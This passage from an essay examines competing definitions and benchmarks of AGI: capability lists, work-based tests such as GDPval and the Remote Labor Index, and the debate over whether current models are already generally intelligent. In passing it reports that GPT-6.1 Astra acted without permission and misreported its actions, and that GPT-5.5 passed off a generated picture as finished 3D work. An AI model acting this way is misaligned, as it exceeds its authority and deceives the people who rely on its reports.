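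DeepMind's list addresses part of this problem. It draws on experiments and brain research as well as test scores, and it includes the capacity for attention to shift to something unexpected. It also treats metacognition and attention as separate faculties, whereas none of Hendrycks's ten domains is devoted to either. Two careful groups produced different lists of ten, which suggests that psychology doesn't determine a single list.

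The equal weights are open to a similar complaint. A version of GPT-5 that could not reason about new problems but had perfect hearing and speed would lose 7 points and gain 11. Its total of 61 would put it above the real GPT-5, though few people would call it more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

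These weights, however, have little effect on the scores of the two models tested. Leaving out hearing and speed raises GPT-5's score from 57 to 60 and GPT-4's from 27 to 30. The choice of average has a far larger effect.

Speed is the more doubtful of the two domains. In people, quick performance on simple tasks correlates with better reasoning, so psychologists have reason to measure it. A model's speed depends partly on its chips and network connection, so the same model could score higher on better hardware. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties for this reason, but they still want testers to report it, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight isn't much use.

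Requiring hearing would exclude some people whose general intelligence nobody doubts. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing and the two points for auditory working memory, and a geometric mean might give her a score near zero. Hearing is useful, and an employer might reasonably ask about it, but we don't require it of humans to count them as generally intelligent.

### Do tools count as memory?

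Software around a model can make up for some of its amnesia by saving notes from earlier conversations and putting them back into the context window, or by letting the model search a collection of documents. Someone might conclude that the zero for storage describes the bare model and is out of date for the product people use.

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one. One example is using a long context window, which is working memory, in place of long-term storage. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model with text, and fails on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They think search hides two other weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no continually updated store of its own experiences. They would prefer something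 like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns.

Their concern about cost and reliability is reasonable, but it is less clear why the mechanism should matter in itself. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if a man with Alzheimer's disease always carries a notebook and relies on it as others rely on memory, the notebook is part of his memory. Burnell and colleagues similarly want testers to ignore how a machine stores information and measure how well the machine keeps track of that information over time.

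Judging by results seems the better rule, and it doesn't require dismissing the complaints about contortions. If long context windows and search fail on tasks that last for weeks, a test that lasts for weeks will show it. If a system with saved notes can apply in December a correction it received in October, without a reminder, it has the ability that an employer or a friend would care about. The system would not earn the points if it failed to consult its notes at the right moment.

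Tools complicate tests meant to isolate one ability. If a model looks up the date of a battle, the tester learns that it can search but nothing about its memory for history. Hendrycks and colleagues set separate rules for some tests, turning search off for common sense but on for current affairs. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the people in the comparison group the same ones. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

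Neither group has yet shown that its scores predict what a system can do outside the tests. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks and that one with weak social cognition will struggle with people, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. A rise in that score from 57 to 65 might come entirely from better hearing and faster responses, which wouldn't help an employer who needed contracts read.

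## Definitions by paid work

Definitions by paid work classify a system as AGI if it can do most of the work that people now earn money for. OpenAI has used a definition of this kind since 2018. These definitions don't require a theory of mental ability, just as an employer who needs contracts read can check whether a system reads them well without having such a theory. But two benchmarks of valuable work gave very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored about 71 per cent on one and 2.5 per cent on the other.

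There is a strong case for these definitions. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Am I Stronger Yet?) argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can hold down a job, rather than whether it can think. Skill at chess or a high IQ score matters mainly as a sign of other abilities, whereas a company that buys a finished report wants the report itself. Prices also weight tasks by what buyers are willing to pay, whereas Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine to get their weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten domains equally. Buyers also have a better reason than the judge in a Turing test to look closely, because they lose money if they accept bad work.

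On this view, the labour market already serves as a test. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the hiring website Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. In those fields, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, and the hourly rate became more useful. This is good evidence that AI has changed the market, but it doesn't show how much of the work a system could do alone, because freelancers use AI too.

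### From the employment test to the OpenAI Charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes him at length. Nilsson thought that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample included computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, roofer's helper, home health aide and dishwasher. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

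MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, considered this test more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree. No single person could pass it, because nobody is trained for every job on the list, so the test compares a machine with the whole workforce.

The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is harder to meet than Nilsson's test in that systems must outperform humans rather than just do acceptable work, but easier in that they need to do only most of the work.

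OpenAI has not kept to this definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. A system could be smarter than humans and still be worse at most paid work, if enough of that work required physical labor. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

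### Strict and loose readings

Each part of the Charter's definition can bear a much stricter or looser meaning.

| Words in the Charter | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "highly autonomous" | Finishes a task alone after a person writes full instructions | Holds a job for months and works out what needs doing |
| "systems" | Many specialised programs that cover the work between them | One system that does all of it |
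| "outperform humans" | Does better, or costs less, than a typical worker | Does better than experts who also use AI |
| "most" | Over half the tasks on some list | Over half of all the money paid for work |
| "economically valuable work" | Work done on a computer | All paid work, including manual work |

How autonomous a system is depends on how reliable it has to be. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports measurements from May 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert about 12 hours, mostly in programming and related fields. For it to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the tasks had to be about a tenth as long, taking an expert about 70 minutes.

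Autonomy is also different from trustworthiness. According to Infobae, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission and didn't always report its actions accurately. Someone could call the model highly autonomous, but an employer would not want it in charge of an office.

The strict reading of "outperform humans" may be harder to meet than it looks, because by 2026 a skilled worker could often use the AI system she was competing with. Even as the system improves, it will rarely do better than she does with its help, as long as she can still find and fix its mistakes.

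### Ng's test and his warning

The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed another work-based test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Its developers don't know the job in advance, so they can't prepare the system for it.

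An advantage of Ng's test is that the subject must learn on the job. A system that forgot its training overnight would do badly, even if it had done well on a list of separate tasks. The test's weakness is that each trial covers only one job. A system that could do 60 per cent of jobs would have a 60 per cent chance of passing a trial with a randomly chosen job, but only about an 8 per cent chance of passing five such trials in a row. A convincing version would therefore need many jobs from very different fields.

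In an earlier letter, *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng warned that the easiest way might be to redefine the term. His example was a robot that recognised itself in a mirror, which journalists had reported as a sign of self-awareness. The robot had met a narrow technical criterion, but readers who didn't know the criterion took "self-awareness" in its ordinary sense. In 2026 he complained that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually mean something much less demanding than the public does.

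The Charter is especially vulnerable to this, since a company can move from the strict readings to the loose ones without changing the text. Ng prefers to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can, but his own test sets a lower bar, because doing well at a few remote jobs would not show that a system can do all such tasks.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's main attempt to measure valuable work. It covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital tasks, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quotation for a customer as a spreadsheet.

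For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, both unlabelled. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judges the model's work as good or better. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work. Judgements of quality were also partly subjective, since pairs of human graders agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

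In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 per cent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, with 74 per cent. No later official score seems to be available. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs its own version, but Infobae reports that in September the company replaced the human professional with an AI model as the fixed point of its scale. That version is now less useful for comparing machines with people.

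Whether a model "outperforms" professionals also depends on whether ties count. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 71 per cent, but it beat the professional in only 50 per cent of comparisons and tied in the other 21 per cent.

Even a perfect score would leave most paid work untested. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of more than $10 trillion in total American wages. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, private data, a company's own software or communication with other people. They gave the model all the relevant context in a single prompt, and its performance fell when they gave it less.

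### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI systems on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly from people who work through Upwork. Each includes a written brief, any files the worker needs, and a professional's finished work. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. One task was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

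Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects on which the machine succeeds is its automation rate. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the AI agent Manus had the highest rate, 2.5 per cent. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2 per cent of the total, so counting money instead of projects would roughly halve its score. Other systems made very basic errors, such as delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

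Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Import AI (2026) gives the record in July as 16.1 per cent. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces the latest scores, from the leaderboard of 10 November. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8.

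Some of this rise comes from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work before submission. The models have improved as well. In the newer setup, Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8, though it had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

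The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which would have been much cheaper than human evaluators. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while humans accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. This is a small case of the Diogenes problem, because the picture looked like the result of the work and a judge had to open the 3D file to discover that GPT-5.5 hadn't done it.

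### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The gap between GPT-5.2's scores of 71 and 2.5 per cent is hard to explain by a difference in the standard of success, because on both benchmarks experts judge whether the machine's work is at least as good as a professional's.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval gives models detailed instructions, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses vaguer briefs from real clients. This difference may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, and Brand and Burnham consider the two benchmarks similar in this respect.

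Brand and Burnham give more weight to task length and the kind of output. Length looks like the weaker explanation, since the Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken humans longer. The kind of output fits the evidence better. GDPval mostly requires research and writing, delivered as text or office files. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that evaluators can inspect in a web browser, so much of it is design, video, sound and 3D modelling, and it excludes jobs such as back-end web programming. The few projects that models completed successfully in early tests included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval's tasks.

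The two results are therefore compatible, and neither measures "most economically valuable work". Suppose a system succeeds at 70 per cent of office documents and 5 per cent of design projects. It can do about 64 per cent of the work if buyers want nine documents for every design project, but only about 38 per cent if they want equal numbers of each. Applying the Charter's definition would require knowing the mix of work across the whole economy, which neither benchmark was designed to reproduce.

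OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra leave the question just as open. AGI Society lists the company's September figures, which include 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of operating a computer), 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Developers choose which results to publish, but the AutomationBench score has some outside support. A post by Wade Foster of Zapier, the software company that owns the benchmark, gives the same score for Astra and 28.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. eChai Ventures reproduces the post. But human evaluators accepted Astra's work on only about a fifth of the freelance projects, so a high score for using a computer doesn't mean that a system can finish what a client has ordered.

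### Tasks, jobs and physical work

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could replace whole professions. They expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Nilsson's list contains an older example of how automating the task a job is named after doesn't necessarily automate the job. Machines have washed dishes for decades, but restaurants still employ dishwashers to scrape, load and stack.

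The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that new technology often changes a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it. A machine could therefore make a job unnecessary without being able to do it. Email reduced the need for people to carry messages around an office, but it can't do the physical work of carrying them. Employment can fall without any machine passing Nilsson's test, so job losses are weak evidence that AGI has arrived.

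Continued employment is weak evidence against AGI as well. Foresight Institute appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a less productive worker can still be worth hiring. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give 50 lessons in a day, and a person can write 2 reports or give 4 lessons. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up 2 reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only half a report. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to have them write reports and let people teach. Everyone could have a job even though machines outperformed humans at everything.

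Manual work raises a simpler problem, because the Charter doesn't limit valuable work to desk work, and roofers and home health aides also do paid work. The limit is a convention, adopted because researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere exclude physical tasks from AGI and because digital work is easier to test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, though driverless cars are an exception. On a literal reading of the Charter, this finding counts against any claim that AGI has arrived. It is reasonable to exclude manual work, but the definition should then say "most economically valuable work on a computer".

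### Transformative AI

Some researchers define the important threshold by its consequences instead of by a list of tasks. Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy popularised the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others make this more exact by specifying a rate of economic growth. If world output grew by 25 per cent a year instead of 3, it would double about every three years instead of every 23.

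The definition directly concerns something governments and workers care about, and it doesn't require any one system to be general. A set of specialised systems that sped up medicine, energy and manufacturing could be transformative. But a highly capable system would not qualify if the law kept it out of use or businesses were slow to adopt it. Patwardhan and colleagues measure what models can do instead of waiting for their economic effects, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. A government that waited for faster growth would recognise transformative AI only after the change was under way. Profit, reportedly used as a threshold in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, has a similar problem and also depends on competition and prices.

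### When the price falls

Market prices are also a problem for the Charter's definition, because automation changes them. Suppose buyers in a small economy spend $60 billion a year on documents and $40 billion on repairs. A new system outperforms people at documents but can't do repairs. Since documents account for 60 per cent of spending, the system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

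Its makers then face competition, and the price of a document falls by three-quarters. The effect depends on how many more documents people order.

| | Documents | Repairs | Documents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $60 billion | $40 billion | 60% |
| Same number of documents | $15 billion | $40 billion | 27% |
| Twice as many | $30 billion | $40 billion | 43% |
| Five times as many | $75 billion | $40 billion | 65% |

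In the second and third cases, the system no longer meets the definition because it has made its own work cheap. It still works exactly as well as before, and people are ordering at least as many documents.

Prices for freelance work are already changing. In a September survey, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that 28.7 per cent of digital freelancers had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Total spending can still rise when prices fall. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13 per cent. These figures imply that total spending rose by about 65 per cent.

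One way to avoid the problem is to hold prices fixed, as statisticians do when they track the cost of the same basket of goods over time. Mazeika and colleagues do this with "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of their original set of projects falls when buyers use the cheapest acceptable option for each. Suppose two projects cost $200 and $600 when humans do them, and AI can do the first for $20 but fails at the second. The total falls from $800 to $620, so autoflation is 22.5 per cent. Because the original prices stay in the calculation, cheaper automation can't reduce the score.

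But a fixed set of tasks goes out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but paid work was changing long before AI. In 1800 most American workers were farm workers, and machines now do most of what they did. A definition based on the work of 1800 might count self-driving tractors and combine harvesters as AGI.

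Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. People who did sums for a living could learn other jobs after calculators replaced them, but the calculators could not. Mazeika and colleagues think that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been built around the particular tasks in a test, would probably have enough general skill to learn new jobs as they appeared. That is plausible for a system that does all the work, but less so for one that does just over half, which is all the Charter requires, because learning unfamiliar work could be among the things it can't do. A tester could check by giving the system a job that didn't exist when its developers trained it, along with the instruction and practice that a new employee would get.

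## The case that general intelligence already exists

Some researchers think that machines have had general intelligence since the first good chatbots, and that later progress has only raised its level. Four academics made a more demanding case in *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that if we judged language models the way we judge one another, we would have to call them generally intelligent. Some critics reply that the models are less capable than they look, while others think that no performance could settle the question.

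### Tasks that nobody trained them for

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) argues that the important distinction is between systems that do only what their engineers had in mind and systems that can do other things too. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, could diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments, but nothing else. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also count a network trained on several tasks as narrow, because its engineers choose the tasks in advance. The language models of 2023 could attempt tasks that their engineers had not chosen.

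Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's main evidence is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt while the numbers inside it stay fixed. For example, they define "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model given only this definition can try to produce pairs such as "give" and "take". They also point to the models' breadth in topics, kinds of task, languages, and media such as images and sound. They limit the claim to information tasks that humans can do, that people can pose and answer in ordinary language, and that have a measurable result. This excludes physical work such as roofing, and any office work that has no exact standard of success.

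Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the AI models of 2023 to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked. Later computers were better, but ENIAC was already general-purpose. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on the 2023 models in the same way.

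A difference between computers and language models weakens the comparison. Given enough time and memory, one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, so an old one mainly lacks speed and storage. Language models have no equivalent property. A model that fails at a task may keep failing however long it runs, and a later model that succeeds may have gained a new ability. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage looks more like a gap in breadth than a low level of an ability it already had. In a comment on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have extended his idea of a universal machine to intelligence.

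Agüera y Arcas has since suggested why one kind of training should produce such breadth. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he suggests language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to master the rest. A model learns by predicting the next word, and good predictions take more than grammar. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay, Melanie Mitchell gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". Grammar rules out "grapes" as the next word, but expecting "deserved" rather than "weighed" takes some knowledge of grades.

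In people, language is a separate faculty. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. He claims that a machine with enough skill in language will also be able to think. The human cases don't refute this, since they show only that thought can survive without language.

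A better objection is that people don't put everything they know into words. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), an exchange of comments on the *Nature* article, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives the example of judges. Their written opinions cite facts and legal doctrine, even when politics or social policy partly influenced the decision. Those reasons are therefore missing from what a model learns by training on the opinions, and Leiter says law professors find that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Another participant asks whether this shows a lack of intelligence or only ignorance. Ignorance seems the better description, since a bright student who had read only the opinions would make the same mistakes. Still, mastering written language isn't enough to do everything people can do.

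### The *Nature* comment

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) is by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and the philosopher David Danks. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. They don't think there is an exact threshold, only a rough one set by clear cases, with humans above it and the pocket calculator below.

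Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out four things that the comment says general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection, because even experts have gaps in their own fields.
- Universality, because no one person can do every cognitive task.
- Human likeness, because the brain is only one way to build a mind.
- Superintelligence, because people are intelligent without exceeding people.

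Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads (international competitions for school pupils), solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have reached the first two levels. They don't think a machine has to reach the third to count as generally intelligent, since hardly any people do. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for the models.

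Several of their replies to objections are short thought experiments, which Daily Nous and its readers quote at length.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models have no picture of the world | They need only predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio |
| Models don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked |
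| Models assert falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and assert them confidently |
| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one |

The reply about bodies is hard to reconcile with the definition. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it an anthropocentric bias to ask for tasks that involve movement. The alien on the radio may well be intelligent, but it might fall short of doing almost everything a human can. Chen and colleagues could fix this by restricting the definition to tasks that don't need a body, as DeepMind's researchers did.

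The reply about goals is better than its critics allow. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations, and that the comment hardly argues against this. One reason for Conner's view, given by a contributor to Leiter Reports, is that nobody has specified the task in a truly unfamiliar situation, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. That is a good reason to want goal-setting in a machine that runs an office, but we would think a person very intelligent if they answered every question well and never started anything. It would also be odd to treat GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to act without permission as evidence of its intelligence.

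People who think AGI already exists also try to explain why so many others disagree. Belkin compares the claim to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, which displaced humans from a privileged place. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite reasonable doubts about the tests, but also devotion to human exceptionalism, commitment to rival theories of AI and worry about the economic effects. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people downgrade an ability to something mechanical whenever a machine acquires it. These explanations may be true of many sceptics, but they don't show that any particular objection is wrong. People who say AGI exists can have motives too. Agüera y Arcas, for example, is a vice-president at Google, which sells language models.

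### The argument from parity

Put as numbered premises, the central argument of the *Nature* comment is this:

1. We credit people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, once it shows enough breadth and depth.
2. Some current models show at least that much breadth and depth.
3. The same behaviour deserves the same verdict, whether it comes from a person or a machine.
4. So some current models have general intelligence.

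The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise or say that the conclusion has no clear meaning. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, says the meaning is unclear because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI has reached it in one sense but not in another. Alison Gopnik would reject premise 1, because she thinks people don't have general intelligence either. Chen and colleagues call that view coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

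### Whether the models show enough

Ben Goertzel denies premise 2. He told Musser that GPT-6 Astra, which he had been using, lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could already do himself. This is a weak objection to parity, because Goertzel is an experienced researcher, and a machine that can do even part of his work is doing more than most people could. If a creative spark means making original discoveries, it belongs to the tier that hardly anyone reaches.

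Musser's article also faults current models for not continuing to learn. This is a stronger criticism, because nearly everyone can keep learning. Goertzel and Pennachin's early definition of AGI already required a system to learn to solve problems unknown to its makers. In-context learning meets part of that requirement, but models don't normally retain what they learn this way after the conversation ends. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory, and doubts that such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent. He is probably right about people. But someone with severe amnesia usually can't hold a job without help, so the comparison gives little support to the claim that current models are AGI if AGI means a machine that can replace workers.

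The longest published reply is Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands their letter in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition to scoring well on tests. Developers often train on the tests or similar material, and the models then do worse when conditions change slightly. Marcus had already rejected Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023).

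In one experiment they cite that bears directly on depth, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the material was marked as uncertain. A commenter on Daily Nous similarly argues that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are likely to be wrong, so human error doesn't excuse false statements by machines as easily as Chen and colleagues suggest.

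Mitchell's examples in The Yale Review concern small changes to easy problems. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to a standard set of school mathematics questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse with such additions. Mitchell concludes that skill at one problem often predicts skill at a similar one in people, but not in machines.

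These tests are old by the standards of the field, and newer models would probably pass some that earlier ones failed. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't handle anything new. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also treat the comment's case as resting largely on the Turing test, though that is only its lowest tier of evidence. Olympiad problems are newly written each year, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But Astra failed most of its freelance projects, which suggests that strong results on short problems still overstate how much work a model can complete.

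Supporters also have to show that a single system meets both tiers. GPT-4.5 passed the San Diego Turing test with a special prompt, but an enhanced version of Google's Gemini won the mathematics medal that one contributor to Leiter Reports cites. We wouldn't credit one person with general intelligence for the combined achievements of two. A single model from late 2026 can probably do both, so this problem weakens the evidence more than the conclusion.

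### Whether the inside matters

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects premise 1. In a comment posted on both blogs, he says that we never judge people by behaviour alone, because we also know that they are human and have normal human brains. His analogy is an apple in a grocery shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if you learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Maudlin also takes Block's list-reading machine to show that good answers can come from something with no intelligence.

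Maudlin is right that behaviour is better evidence of intelligence when fewer other things could explain it. But a model that solves new problems can't be relying on a simple list of stored answers, so its behaviour can still be strong evidence. Maudlin also says that a machine must produce its answers in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, but admits that we don't understand how we produce ours. Until someone says which similarities count, it is hard to use his condition to exclude any particular machine.

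Vannacci (2026) denies premise 3 in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*. He argues that a language model is less mysterious than the human mind because we know how the model works: it predicts the next fragment of text by statistical optimisation. In his view, this mechanism explains the model's behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

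No machine could meet this condition, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does, whether or not anyone can follow the details. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but his own test excludes it. If neuroscientists completely explained the brain, the same reasoning would imply that people aren't intelligent either. Predicting the next fragment also only describes a model's task. It doesn't explain how the model gets a hard proof right, and Leon Bergen says that researchers still lack a detailed account of this.

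Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, also denies premise 3 and objects to the definition. He thinks it is circular, since a "cognitive" task is usually one that takes intelligence, and too broad, since a simulation of intelligence could meet it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't dug up pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another. He says that computers only simulate this, as stage magicians only simulate magic, and that improving the simulation would not change that.

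The gold example is a good one, and it is a case of the Diogenes problem. The comparison with magic assumes what Feser needs to prove. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about whether a computer's methods could amount to reasoning. A commenter on his blog asks whether there is any specific thing a computer will never do because it lacks intelligence, and Feser doesn't name one in his post. If no such thing exists, he and Chen may agree about everything a machine can do.

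Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more useful version of the claim that process matters. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Two systems that give the same answers by different methods may differ sharply on the next problem. Researchers can test for this, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig welcome criticism based on such tests. They reject only the demand that a system be built in a particular way even if it passes every test.

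Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet or use so much computing power on the simplest question. This resembles Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning, and it makes the amount of data and computing power a system uses a relevant difference under premise 3. But Bach goes on to describe a system that is more compact than a human, has read far less, and learns and reasons much better. No person meets that standard, so general intelligence can't require it if people are generally intelligent.

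A more modest version would require only human efficiency. One contributor to Leiter Reports says that comparing models with people is like firing a shell from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The analogy is persuasive mostly because a shell can't steer. An airliner uses far more energy than a bird, and it still flies. Chen and colleagues' example of a chess master supports the same point about skills already acquired. The point is less convincing for skills a system still has to acquire, because a system that needs a million examples will be useless where only ten exist.

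### Failures that no person would have

Chen and colleagues want a standard that requires no more of machines than of people, which makes it unexpectedly lenient. If there are ten basic abilities, and every person lacks at most three but people differ in which, then a standard that everyone meets can't require a particular ability that someone lacks. The simplest choice is to require any seven of the ten. A machine could then qualify without being able to remember yesterday, notice the unexpected or tell when it is guessing, even if no person lacks all three abilities.

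A definition could exclude the machine by allowing only combinations of gaps that occur in people, but it would also exclude French's intelligent alien. People also make mistakes that would seem bizarre in a machine, such as forgetting a telephone number within a minute of hearing it. If general intelligence depends on how much a system can do, the strangeness of its gaps shouldn't count against it, and the machine's passing isn't a flaw in the lenient standard.

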